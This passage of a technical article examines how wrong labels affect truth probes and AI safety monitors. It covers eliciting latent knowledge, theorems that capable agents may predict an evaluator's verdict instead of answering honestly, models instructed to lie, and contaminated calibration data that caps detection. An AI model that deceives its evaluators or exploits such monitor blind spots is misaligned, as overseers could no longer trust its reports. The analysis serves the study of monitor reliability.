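where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was 78.5%. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions perfectly, so γ was 100% and the labels could not distinguish lying from receiving the instruction. Collecting 25 trials on which the labels disagree takes about 100 trials when γ is 75%, but 2,500 when it is 99%.

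### What is true and what a person would believe

In Jayabahu's game, the experimenter knows the true bit and can add trials that separate it from the prescribed answer. This is harder when people supply the labels, because a label then records what the labeller believed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. A second component, the reporter, reads the AI's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases they understand well enough to label confidently.

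At least two kinds of reporter fit these labels. A "direct translator" converts what the AI has worked out into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Whenever people judge correctly, the two give the same answers and so have the same training loss. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

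Label errors make this worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a trick fools them in 20. If both reporters always give their answer a probability of 0.99, the simulator's total log loss is about 10, because it matches every label. The translator's is about 102, because it contradicts the 20 wrong labels. Training would therefore favour the simulator even though 98% of the labels are correct.

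Better labels can rule out some wrong reporters but may not rule out all of them. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person secretly tamper with the vault and label the result. This person knows things that an ordinary observer would miss, so a reporter that imitates such an observer would make mistakes. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, one who checks for every trick a person could think of, would still fit the labels. If people label with the help of AI assistants, a reporter could fit by saying what the best-informed person would believe. It could still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

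Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, without estimating how likely the failure is. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Some evidence for probes is encouraging. Jayabahu reports that Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that probes fitted on truthful contexts usually tracked the model's latent knowledge rather than its output, provided the probes were applied to the middle layers.

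#### The formal version and its assumptions

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into theorems. They represent the world as a network of variables that influence one another. For a question about a variable Y, the honest answer and the rewarded answer are:

honest answer = the most probable value of Y, given the agent's beliefs and observations

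rewarded answer = the most probable value of Y, given what the evaluator observes

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and gets every label right because the faults are easy to see. An agent that reports its own best guess and one that predicts the engineer's verdict both earn full reward. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

According to one theorem, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent capable enough to maximise its reward will predict the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. Unpredictable mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, since the agent's best guess about the truth may still earn the most reward. Systematic and random label errors in probe training differ in the same way.

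The other theorem applies even if every training label is correct. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, so feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty.

The theorems depend on strong assumptions:

- The agent is "robustly capable", meaning that it acts optimally under every relevant change in the distribution of inputs.
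- The agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them.
- The agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes.
- For the theorem about correct labels, training has no preference among the capable agents that fit the feedback.
- For the theorem about learnable mistakes, the agent makes a single decision that affects nothing but its reward, and the best decision depends on the state of the world. Even then, the result covers almost all such environments rather than every one.

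A linear probe can use only the cues that the activations contain. When several directions separate the training data, logistic regression with a penalty on large weights favours one that separates the classes by a wide margin. The probe is therefore likely to learn whichever property the model represents more strongly. That property could be the truth, but the labels don't ensure that it is.

### Does dropping the labels help?

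Human labels can teach a probe to imitate people, so a team could try training without them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) doesn't need claims labeled true or false. It feeds the model each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and looks for a direction along which the two versions receive confident, opposite scores. But other properties also reverse when "Yes" becomes "No", such as whether the answer agrees with a person mentioned in the prompt. Aliasing therefore remains, and the team has no labels to rule out any of the alternatives.

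Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. Some only prompted the model, while others trained probes. They trained one probe on labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it would generalise.

#### Features that displace truth

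In one test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. When the team added a remark to the prompt that a professor favoured one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Most methods' accuracy changed by less than five points when the team added punctuation to a random solution, and by less than two when they changed its tense.

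Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods find whatever feature is most salient to the model, and that a professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation. But a professor's opinion is also evidence about which solution is correct. If Llama's own estimate was uncertain, the remark may have changed it, and the probe could have been reading the changed estimate accurately.

A test on political statements is harder to explain this way. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Nearly every method's predictions matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The only exceptions were probes that combined many directions of greatest variation, found by principal component analysis.

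#### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Most real data for a safety monitor are harmless. The team imitated this with sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version.

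In their summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues note that performance was already low on balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length. On maths problems, CCS did worse than on balanced data when every training solution was correct, but at least as well when every solution was wrong, which the team found surprising.

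The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores and save extreme scores for the maths. The team measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

with both kinds of question weighted equally. The value is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the opinions all receive nearly the same intermediate score. Every method scored below 60%, including some whose AUROC on the maths problems was above 0.8. Some methods had learned to separate maths from politics. Another, which repeatedly fed the model its own earlier answers as examples, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

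For the fully unsupervised probes, Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which end of the direction meant "true", which a team without labels couldn't do. Combining CCS with the labelled number comparisons, or combining many probes, only sometimes improved results. The mixture of maths and politics is artificial, and the researchers didn't test methods that retrain the whole model. But a team with no reliable labels for its own task couldn't tell whether its probe had failed in one of these ways.

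### What is true and what the model believes

Labels that record facts about the world, like those in the sycophancy data described earlier, can differ from what the model believes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a probe trained on such labels may learn the researchers' view of the world rather than the model's.

One proposal sorts statements into three categories. A statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support, and neither if both lack enough support. A probe with only two classes must still label statements in the third category as true or false.

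Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added statements about invented cities, drugs and words to sets of real facts, and trained probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The two-class probes could abstain when uncertain, but they often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. Probes trained with a third class did much better.

The third class solves only part of the problem. The labels for real facts still came from reference databases, so they could differ from what a model had learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also acknowledge that invented names may not represent ordinary ignorance well. A probe might detect that a name is unfamiliar without detecting whether the model lacks knowledge of a real place.

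Using only well-known facts, as Marks and Tegmark did, reduces the mismatch between the world and the model's beliefs. But it also increases aliasing, because the model both believes well-known truths and finds them likely. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes, trained on factual statements, may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The study applies them to plausible falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. A separate probe that distinguished these falsehoods from claims that were false even by that era's standards learned a direction nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's. This suggests that the truth probe wasn't simply detecting what people of that era would have accepted, but it doesn't rule out other aliases.

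When two properties fit the same labels, intervening on the model can provide further evidence about what a probe measures. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations along each probe's direction and measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct next words than of random ones. The standardised effect was 0.44 for their three-class probe and 0.16 for the difference-in-means probe. However, another probe reached 0.41 despite generalising poorly to new topics, so a direction can affect the model's answers without being a reliable measure of truth.

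#### Relabelling fiction as truth

The boundary a probe learns for "true" also depends on how researchers label statements that are neither true nor false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured this effect in the same 16 models. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabelled one group of the other statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its judgments changed.

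One group of statements came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Another used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." As a control, the team relabelled random numbers with the same average and spread as real activations. The contamination share in the table is the fraction of all examples labelled "true" that the team had relabelled, calculated from the full dataset sizes.

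| Topic | Fiction: contamination share | Fiction: judgments changed | Invented names: contamination share | Invented names: judgments changed | Random numbers: judgments changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 20% | 1.1% | 39% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Medicines | 21% | 1.3% | 25% | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Word definitions | 50% | 8.2% | 59% | 40.6% | 7.3% |

Relabelling fiction changed few judgments, and for cities and medicines it changed fewer than relabelling random numbers did. This is probably because fictional statements have distinctive activations. For cities, the distance between the activations of fictional and true statements was 2.28 on the team's measure, compared with 0.58 for statements with invented names and 0.40 for ordinary false statements. A probe can classify a distant group as true without much change to how it classifies real facts. Statements with invented names are closer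 to the true ones, so classifying them as true requires a larger change.

Part of the difference comes from the amount of relabelling, because the 40.6% figure is for a dataset in which invented statements made up most of the "true" class. The comparison is fairest for medicines, where the contamination shares are similar. Even there, invented names changed about nine times as many judgments as fiction did.

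For word definitions, expanding the "true" class unexpectedly made the probe stop classifying many statements as true. These statements accounted for 32.7 of the 40.6 percentage points of changed classifications. The probe's new direction was often nearly perpendicular to its old one.

Dies and colleagues interpret such changes as weaknesses in how the models represent truth. But relabelling changed only the probe, not the activations. As with Jayabahu's refitted probes, a large shift may mean only that several boundaries can separate the same activations and that the probe learned a different one from the new labels.

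## What do wrong test labels do to a monitor's reported score?

Wrong test labels distort a monitor's reported score without changing the monitor itself. The score is too low if the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the labeller's mistakes, and too high if the monitor repeats most of the labeller's mistakes. In the second case, a faulty monitor can score higher than a perfect one.

### Errors unrelated to the score

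AUROC compares random positives with random negatives. When some test labels are wrong, each pair comes from the labelled groups instead, and shares a and b of those groups belong to the other class. Suppose the mislabelled examples are typical of their true class, so the monitor scores them like the rest of that class. If A is the true AUROC, there are four kinds of pair:

| The "positive" is really | The "negative" is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the "positive" scores higher |
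|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| negative | positive | ab | 1 − A |
| positive | positive | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| negative | negative | a(1 − b) | ½ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(A − ½)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. With a = b = 0.05, a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.99 scores 0.941, and a perfect monitor scores only 0.95. The maximum score is 1 − (a + b)/2, which equals the accuracy of the labels when the two labelled groups are the same size.

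Wrong test labels make good monitors hard to tell apart. A monitor with a true AUROC of 0.98 misranks twice as many pairs as one with 0.99. On the noisy labels, the two appear to misrank 6.8% and 5.9% of pairs, so the first looks only about 15% worse. Wrong labels also add sampling error. On 500 labelled positives and 500 labelled negatives, a perfect monitor's score would have a standard error of about 0.008, compared with zero if the labels were correct. That is nearly as large as the measured gap of 0.009 between the two monitors. Testing both on the same examples cancels only part of this error.

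The formula implies that, with enough data, label errors don't change the ranking of monitors tested on the same set, but they can change it when monitors are tested on different sets. The 0.99 monitor, which scores 0.941 on noisy labels, would look worse than a 0.95 monitor tested on correct ones. A team that knew a + b could correct the score, but a small error in a + b can noticeably change the result. A measured 0.941 implies a true AUROC of 0.979 if a + b is 0.08, 0.990 if it is 0.10, and an impossible 1.001 if it is 0.12.

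Menon and colleagues prove the same relation for balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Ordinary accuracy does not always follow this relation, so label errors can make a worse threshold score higher. In the earlier example, reviewers overlook 30% of deceptive answers. Measured on the true labels, the best threshold for those labels has an accuracy of 93.3%, and the best threshold for the noisy labels has an accuracy of 92.4%. Measured on the noisy labels, the first threshold's accuracy is 80.3% and the second's is 80.9%.

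AUROC is also safer for comparing monitors than for training them. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that a training loss designed to maximise AUROC is guaranteed to keep the same minimum under this noise if it is symmetric, like the unhinged loss. With non-symmetric losses, such as the logistic loss, wrong labels add terms that can move the minimum.

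### When the monitor repeats the labeller's mistakes

The formula for AUROC fails if the monitor tends to be wrong on the same examples as the labels. The effect is easiest to see with accuracy. Let e be the share of test labels that are wrong, and q the monitor's error rate on those mislabelled examples. With only two classes, a monitor that is wrong about a mislabelled example agrees with its label, so the test counts the mistake as a success. It also counts each correct answer on a mislabelled example as a failure. Therefore

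measured accuracy = true accuracy + e(2q − 1)

The score is too high whenever the monitor repeats more than half of the labeller's mistakes.

The LLM judge in the earlier example labels 70% of harmful fiction benign, and harmful fiction makes up 8% of the data. A probe that learns to call all harmful fiction benign but makes no other errors has a true accuracy of 92%. If the same judge labels the test set, 5.6% of the test labels are wrong. The probe repeats all of these errors, so its measured accuracy is 97.6%. A perfect monitor would score 94.4%, so a team that relied on this test would choose the faulty probe.

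### The TRIVIA+ experiment

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of label errors by scoring the same detectors against several sets of labels. Its dataset, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers by three language models to questions about a supplied text. The texts average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000. To find more hallucinations, the team selected questions for which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Of the answers in the dataset, 35% contained a claim that the text contradicted or didn't mention.

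Eighteen annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence. After two rounds of training, each was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, two who agreed would have been right at least 92% of the time, so they may have shared some mistakes.

The team therefore collected several votes for each answer. In the first round, two annotators voted, with two more added if they disagreed and another two if there was still no clear majority. For the remaining two-thirds of the data, the team removed the least reliable annotators and collected three votes per answer. An answer counted as hallucinated if any sentence in it was unsupported. Chen and colleagues call the resulting labels clean, although some are probably wrong.

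They then made four noisy sets:

- **Judge:** a commercial language model labelled every answer. It matched the clean labels 74.9% of the time.
- **Dissenting worker:** the team picked an annotator at random and restored all of that person's outvoted labels, adding more annotators until enough labels were wrong.
- **Dissenting label:** the team replaced randomly chosen final labels with votes that had disagreed with them.
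- **Random flips:** the team reversed labels at random.

Chen and colleagues report a noise level of 15% for all four sets, but the judge's accuracy implies that about 25% of its labels were wrong.

#### Effects on training and testing

The team scored detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that are really hallucinated and the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. A version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on clean labels reached an F1 of 0.663 on the clean test labels. Training on the noisy sets reduced this to between 0.631 and 0.643, with no clear difference between random and patterned errors. The test set had only 645 answers, too few to reveal a small difference. The F1 scores of two detectors that use only a few labelled examples in a prompt changed by at most 0.014.

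Noisy test labels had a much larger effect. The table shows F1 and accuracy for detectors trained with only clean labels or with no labels.

| Detector | Clean | Judge | Dissenting worker | Dissenting label | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's prompt | 0.694 / 74.9% | – | 0.680 / 72.4% | 0.651 / 70.7% | 0.609 / 66.4% |
| Judge's prompt with examples | 0.692 / 73.8% | 0.929 / 93.0% | 0.682 / 71.6% | 0.636 / 68.4% | 0.613 / 65.6% |
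| Optimised prompt | 0.670 / 71.8% | 0.912 / 91.3% | 0.664 / 69.9% | 0.622 / 67.0% | 0.607 / 64.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 / 75.7% | 0.763 / 74.7% | 0.678 / 71.0% | 0.644 / 69.2% | 0.611 / 57.8% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 / 72.7% | 0.708 / 68.5% | 0.664 / 71.6% | 0.612 / 66.5% | 0.620 / 60.5% |

The second and third detectors are variations on the judge's prompt, one with three added examples and one rewritten by an automatic tool. Their F1 was below 0.7 on clean labels and above 0.9 on the judge's labels. Given their accuracies, the formula above with e = 0.251 shows that they repeated about 88% and 89% of the judge's mistakes.

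Randomly flipping labels lowered every score. For the three prompt-based detectors, the formula predicts the measured accuracy to within about a percentage point, assuming they were wrong as often on flipped examples as on the others.

Random flips lowered these three detectors' accuracy by seven to nine points, but the dissenting-worker labels, which contained as many errors, lowered it by only about two. This implies that the detectors were wrong on 42–44% of the answers the dissenting workers mislabelled, well above their overall error rates of 25–28%. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators dissent on hard answers, which detectors also often get wrong.

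SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer for consistency with other sampled answers, and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B both had a higher F1 but a lower accuracy on the judge's labels than on the clean labels. The judge marked about 47% of answers as hallucinated, while the clean labels marked 35%, and a high F1 is easier to reach when there are more positives. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.52 on the clean labels and 0.64 on the judge's. A higher F1 on the judge's labels therefore doesn't by itself show that a detector makes the same mistakes as the judge.

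All five detectors are language models that read text, not probes that read activations. The formula also applies to probes, but the 88% figure doesn't, because the detectors behind it were built from the judge's own prompt. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B is more like a probe, but it learned from human labels, so its training did not teach it to imitate the judge. A probe trained on a judge's labels learns to imitate the judge as far as the activations it reads allow.

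### Probes trained and tested on the same judge's labels

McKenzie and colleagues trained and tested their high-stakes probes on GPT-4o's labels. Human raters agreed with those labels 93% of the time on medical reports, but only 75% of the time on the Aya Redteaming prompts, where the probes still reached an AUROC of 0.90. The Aya test set had equal numbers of each label, so if GPT-4o had mislabeled 25% of it, and its errors were unrelated to the probes' own, the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.75. Either GPT-4o was right more often than the raters' answers suggest, or the probes shared its mistakes. The first explanation is plausible, since the raters often disagreed with each other about these prompts.

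The team wrote prompts that exposed mistakes GPT-4o's labels might have hidden. One asked whether it was wrong to go through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. The probe classified this as high-stakes, but not after the team removed the word "emergency". That word was also among the best predictors of a high-stakes label in the training data. If GPT-4o had made the same mistake because of that word, the test would have counted the probe's answer as correct.

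In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag fabricated names, dates and citations, using labels from Claude Sonnet 4 with web search. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. The team also tested Claude on paraphrased Wikipedia text in which they had planted 904 errors. Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

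The planted errors that Claude missed were ones it had not extracted, so a test that scores only extracted entities would exclude such errors. Claude correctly labelled every planted error it did extract, so b = 0. The value of a depends on how common fabricated entities are. If 30% of the extracted entities were actually fabricated, a 15.8% false positive rate would make a about 27%, and unrelated errors would cap the AUROC at about 0.87. On one test set, Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.910 for a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.933 for one on a 70-billion-parameter model. Both exceed this cap, so under these assumptions the probes must make some of the same false alarms as Claude.

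The probe could plausibly make some of the same errors as the labels. Claude was told to mark a claim "Insufficient Information" if it couldn't verify it, and the team counted such claims as hallucinated. An obscure but true fact could therefore be labeled hallucinated, and a probe that detects how unfamiliar a name is to the model would also flag it. However, the true share of fabricated entities may be higher than 30%, and the error rates on Wikipedia text may not apply to the models' own answers.

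Labels carry a similar risk when a judge model assigns them from memory. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, had GPT-5 mini judge long answers this way because the prompts came without reference answers. If GPT-5 mini learned the same false claim as the model that wrote the answer, GPT-5 mini and the detector may both classify that claim as factual.

### Does a second judge help?

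Obeso and colleagues also rescored their probes on labels from Claude Opus 4. AUROC rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923 for the smaller model and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the larger. If the probes had mainly learned mistakes that only Sonnet makes, their scores should have fallen. But the test can't detect mistakes that both Claude models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models from the same developer.

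Using a different developer's model may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but pairs of judges were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges with an 8% error rate, that correlation means about 5% of the answers they agree on are wrong, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent.

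Adding more judges brings diminishing returns when their errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five smaller open models, using two prompts for each. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. The errors of frontier and smaller models had a correlation of only 0.07, so a weaker judge can be a more independent check, although it makes more mistakes. A completely different kind of judge is not necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a commercial decision model.

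Some of these shared errors may be wrong reference labels. If a reference label is wrong, two judges who answer correctly both appear to make the same mistake. Land and Bikel found many suspect labels in RewardBench, the source of the 400 pairs. They also found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores responses and ranks highly on RewardBench 2, gave the answer marked correct on 78% of the questions they had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. These wrong labels raised its score. Its training data may have included the benchmark's questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

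### How to check with a small gold set

A team can test for shared errors by having people carefully relabel a sample of the test set without seeing the judge's labels or the monitor's scores. The sample should cover each type of content separately. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark on research integrity, three people each labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five prompt styles. Agreement among the people, and between them and the LLM judges, was lowest on covert prompts, a difference that an overall figure would have hidden.

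The team then scores the monitor twice on the same examples, once with the judge's labels and once with the gold labels, and counts how many of the judge's mistakes the monitor repeats. In this invented example, the probe calls all fiction benign, although half of it is harmful:

| Content | Examples | Judge's mistakes | Mistakes the probe repeats | Accuracy on judge's labels | Accuracy on gold labels |
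|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 200 | 70 | 70 | 85% | 50% |
| Other requests | 200 | 10 | 1 | 91% | 95% |

On other requests, the probe is wrong on one of the ten mislabelled examples and nine of the 190 correctly labelled ones. These rates are similar enough to be consistent with unrelated errors, and the judge's labels make the probe look slightly worse than it is. On fiction, the probe repeats all 70 of the judge's mistakes, so the judge's labels hide most of the probe's failures. The comparison of error rates should be separate for true positives and true negatives, because a monitor's error rate may differ between them. Ten mislabelled examples give only a rough estimate, and even a larger gold set leaves some uncertainty about the monitor's true rates.

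The gold set has to include examples on which the monitor and the judge agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Relabelling only the disagreements would save time, but it would miss the mistakes that the monitor and the judge share. In the fiction example, it would mean checking 30 requests, finding that the judge was right about all of them, and missing the 70 shared mistakes.

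## Why do a few wrong labels matter so much when harmful cases are rare?

A strict monitor's threshold depends on a handful of high-scoring examples, so a few wrong labels can move it a long way. Suppose a team wants its monitor to flag 0.1% of harmless traffic. It collects 10,000 conversations that it assumes are harmless and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags ten of them. If 50 of the conversations are actually attacks, and the probe correctly scores every attack above every harmless conversation, the threshold falls between the tenth and eleventh highest-scoring attacks. The monitor will then miss four out of five similar attacks, even though only 0.5% of the labels were wrong.

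Setting thresholds this way is common. Anthropic's team set thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat in its tests, and Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts. Data labelled benign sometimes contains attacks. In a sample of eight records, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) found one labelled benign that explicitly asked for software to hijack a vehicle's control system. The detector had flagged it, which counted as a false positive.

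### The ceiling on detection

Let b be the share of the supposedly harmless data that is really harmful. Alarms on these data come from both groups, so

measured false positive rate = (1 − b) · FPR + b · TPR

where FPR and TPR are the true rates. If the threshold makes the measured rate equal to t, then b · TPR can't exceed t, and

TPR ≤ t / b

With t = 0.1% and b = 0.5%, the monitor can catch at most 20% of attacks, no matter how good the probe is. When b is below t, the hidden attacks use up only part of the alarm budget.

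The next table applies this to two probes with t = 0.1%. For each probe, the scores of harmless and harmful conversations follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart for the weaker probe and five for the stronger one.

| Hidden attacks (b) | Ceiling | Attacks caught, weaker probe | Attacks caught, stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46% | 97% |
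| 0.05% | None | 44% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The stronger probe catches twice as many attacks as the weaker one when the data is clean, but their results are almost equal when the data contains 0.5% hidden attacks. A team comparing them might then decide that the better probe isn't worth the effort. The problem is hard to see in AUROC, because the hidden attacks lower the stronger probe's measured value only from 0.9998 to 0.997.

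Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect on six image datasets. They hid outliers among the supposedly normal images used to set the detector's threshold, with a target false positive rate of 1%. When 1% of these images were outliers, the actual false positive rate was 0.8% and the detector caught about 14% fewer outliers than with a clean calibration set. When 5% were outliers, the rate was 0.4% and the detector caught about half as many as with the clean set. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the images without checking them overcorrected, raising the false positive rate to 3.6%, because some of the deleted images were normal.

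The ceiling comes from setting a hard limit on the false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of errors, which has no such limit. With their ten-to-one weighting, a good probe would still minimise the sum by flagging nearly everything harmful, unless the hidden share exceeded 10%. But a weighted sum doesn't guarantee any particular false positive rate. Among the team's probes, the rate on ordinary test prompts ranged from 0.1% to 1.9%.

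A looser limit on the false positive rate also avoids the ceiling. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) allows monitors a rate of up to 10%, so the ceiling matters only if b exceeds 10%. For a deployed monitor with a limit of 0.1%, the ceiling starts to matter at one hidden attack per thousand conversations.

### When hidden attacks differ from known ones

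Strictly, t/b limits detection only of the hidden attacks. It applies to known attacks as well if the monitor scores both kinds alike.

If the hidden attacks score higher than the known ones, detection of the known ones can fall below t/b. Suppose the 50 hidden attacks in the opening example are blunt requests, while the known attacks are carefully disguised. All ten alarms go to blunt requests, and the monitor may catch none of the disguised attacks.

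Hidden attacks that score lower use less of the alarm budget, so the monitor may catch many more known attacks than t/b. But it will miss most of the hidden ones, and a test on known attacks won't reveal this. Detection rates can differ widely between kinds of attack. Among harmful requests with indirect wording, Karne's linear probe caught 67% of those the target model refused but only 21% of those it answered. This problem is likely to affect a team that first filters obvious attacks out of its traffic, because the subtle ones remain.

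Harmless users are hardly affected in either case. Rearranging the formula for the measured rate gives

FPR = t − b(TPR − t) / (1 − b)

where TPR now refers to the hidden attacks. The true false positive rate exceeds t only if the monitor flags hidden attacks less often than t. Bashari and colleagues prove a similar bound for finite samples. Even if the monitor flags no hidden attacks, the rate rises only to t/(1 − b), which is 0.1005% in the example.

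Unlabelled traffic can't show how much of the alarm budget hidden attacks are using. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, constructs two situations with identical traffic. In one, harmless users have started sending unusual inputs; in the other, the same inputs are outliers that the monitor should catch. Any rule that limits false alarms in the first situation must miss outliers in the second. The monitor can catch at most t/(b + t(1 − b)) of the outliers, or 16.7% with the numbers above. This limit is slightly lower than t/b because the outliers look exactly like the highest-scoring harmless inputs, so the monitor can't catch them without raising some false alarms.

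### Harmless examples among the known attacks

The reverse error has a similar formula. If a share a of the labelled attacks is really harmless, then

measured true positive rate = (1 − a) · TPR + a · FPR

If 10% of the examples labeled as attacks are actually harmless (a = 10%), a perfect monitor appears to catch only 90% of attacks. This understates the monitor's performance, but the label errors don't change the threshold if the team set it using only harmless data.

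Label errors move the threshold a great deal if the team requires a minimum detection rate. Suppose 10% of the examples labeled as attacks are actually harmless (a = 10%). To reach a measured detection rate of 95%, even a probe that catches every real attack must also flag half of those harmless examples. If they resemble ordinary traffic, the monitor will flag half of all harmless conversations. If they are borderline cases, such as questions from people defending computer systems, the false alarms will fall mainly on those users.

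### One day of alarms

The share of alarms that are real also depends on the base rate p, the fraction of traffic that is harmful:

share of real alarms = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score because misuse is rare in real traffic but common in a benchmark built to study it.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and uses the weaker probe from the table above. The team set the threshold to flag 0.1% of a calibration set, which is either clean or contains 0.5% hidden attacks.

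| Attacks that day | Calibration set | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Clean | 46 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.5% hidden attacks | 19 | 52 | 27% |
| 5,000 | Clean | 2,320 | 995 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% hidden attacks | 948 | 52 | 95% |

At both base rates, the hidden attacks make the monitor catch fewer than half as many attacks, yet a larger share of its alarms are real. Reviewers who see only the alarms would think the monitor had improved.

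With 100 attacks a day, a team can detect the problem from the alarm count. If it believed the measured false positive rate of 0.1%, it would expect about 1,000 false alarms, but the monitor raises only 71 alarms in total. The count no longer helps if the calibration set is a random sample of the same traffic, as in the last row. The monitor then raises the expected 1,000 alarms, and the only clue is that nearly all of them are real.

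### Correcting the threshold for label noise

Neyman–Pearson classification limits one error rate and minimises the other. For a monitor, this usually means catching as many attacks as possible while keeping the false positive rate below a limit t. A standard method, the umbrella algorithm, ranks held-out harmless examples by score and chooses a threshold strict enough to allow for sampling error. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 0.1%, it needs at least 2,995 examples. With 10,000 examples, it allows only four alarms, rather than the ten that would equal 0.1% of the sample. If 50 of the 10,000 were attacks mislabelled as harmless, a perfect probe would catch only 8% of similar attacks, because the 50 would score highest and the threshold would allow alarms on only four of them.

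Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, show how to correct this when the noise is class-dependent. In terms of the contamination shares a and b, their result is

FPR = measured FPR − b/(1 − a − b) · (measured TPR − measured FPR)

The two measured rates come from the noisy data, so only a and b require outside knowledge. Suppose the perfect probe in the opening example flags all 50 hidden attacks. Its measured false positive rate is 0.5%, five times the limit. Subtracting the correction, which is also 0.5%, gives a true rate of zero, so the team can accept the lower threshold.

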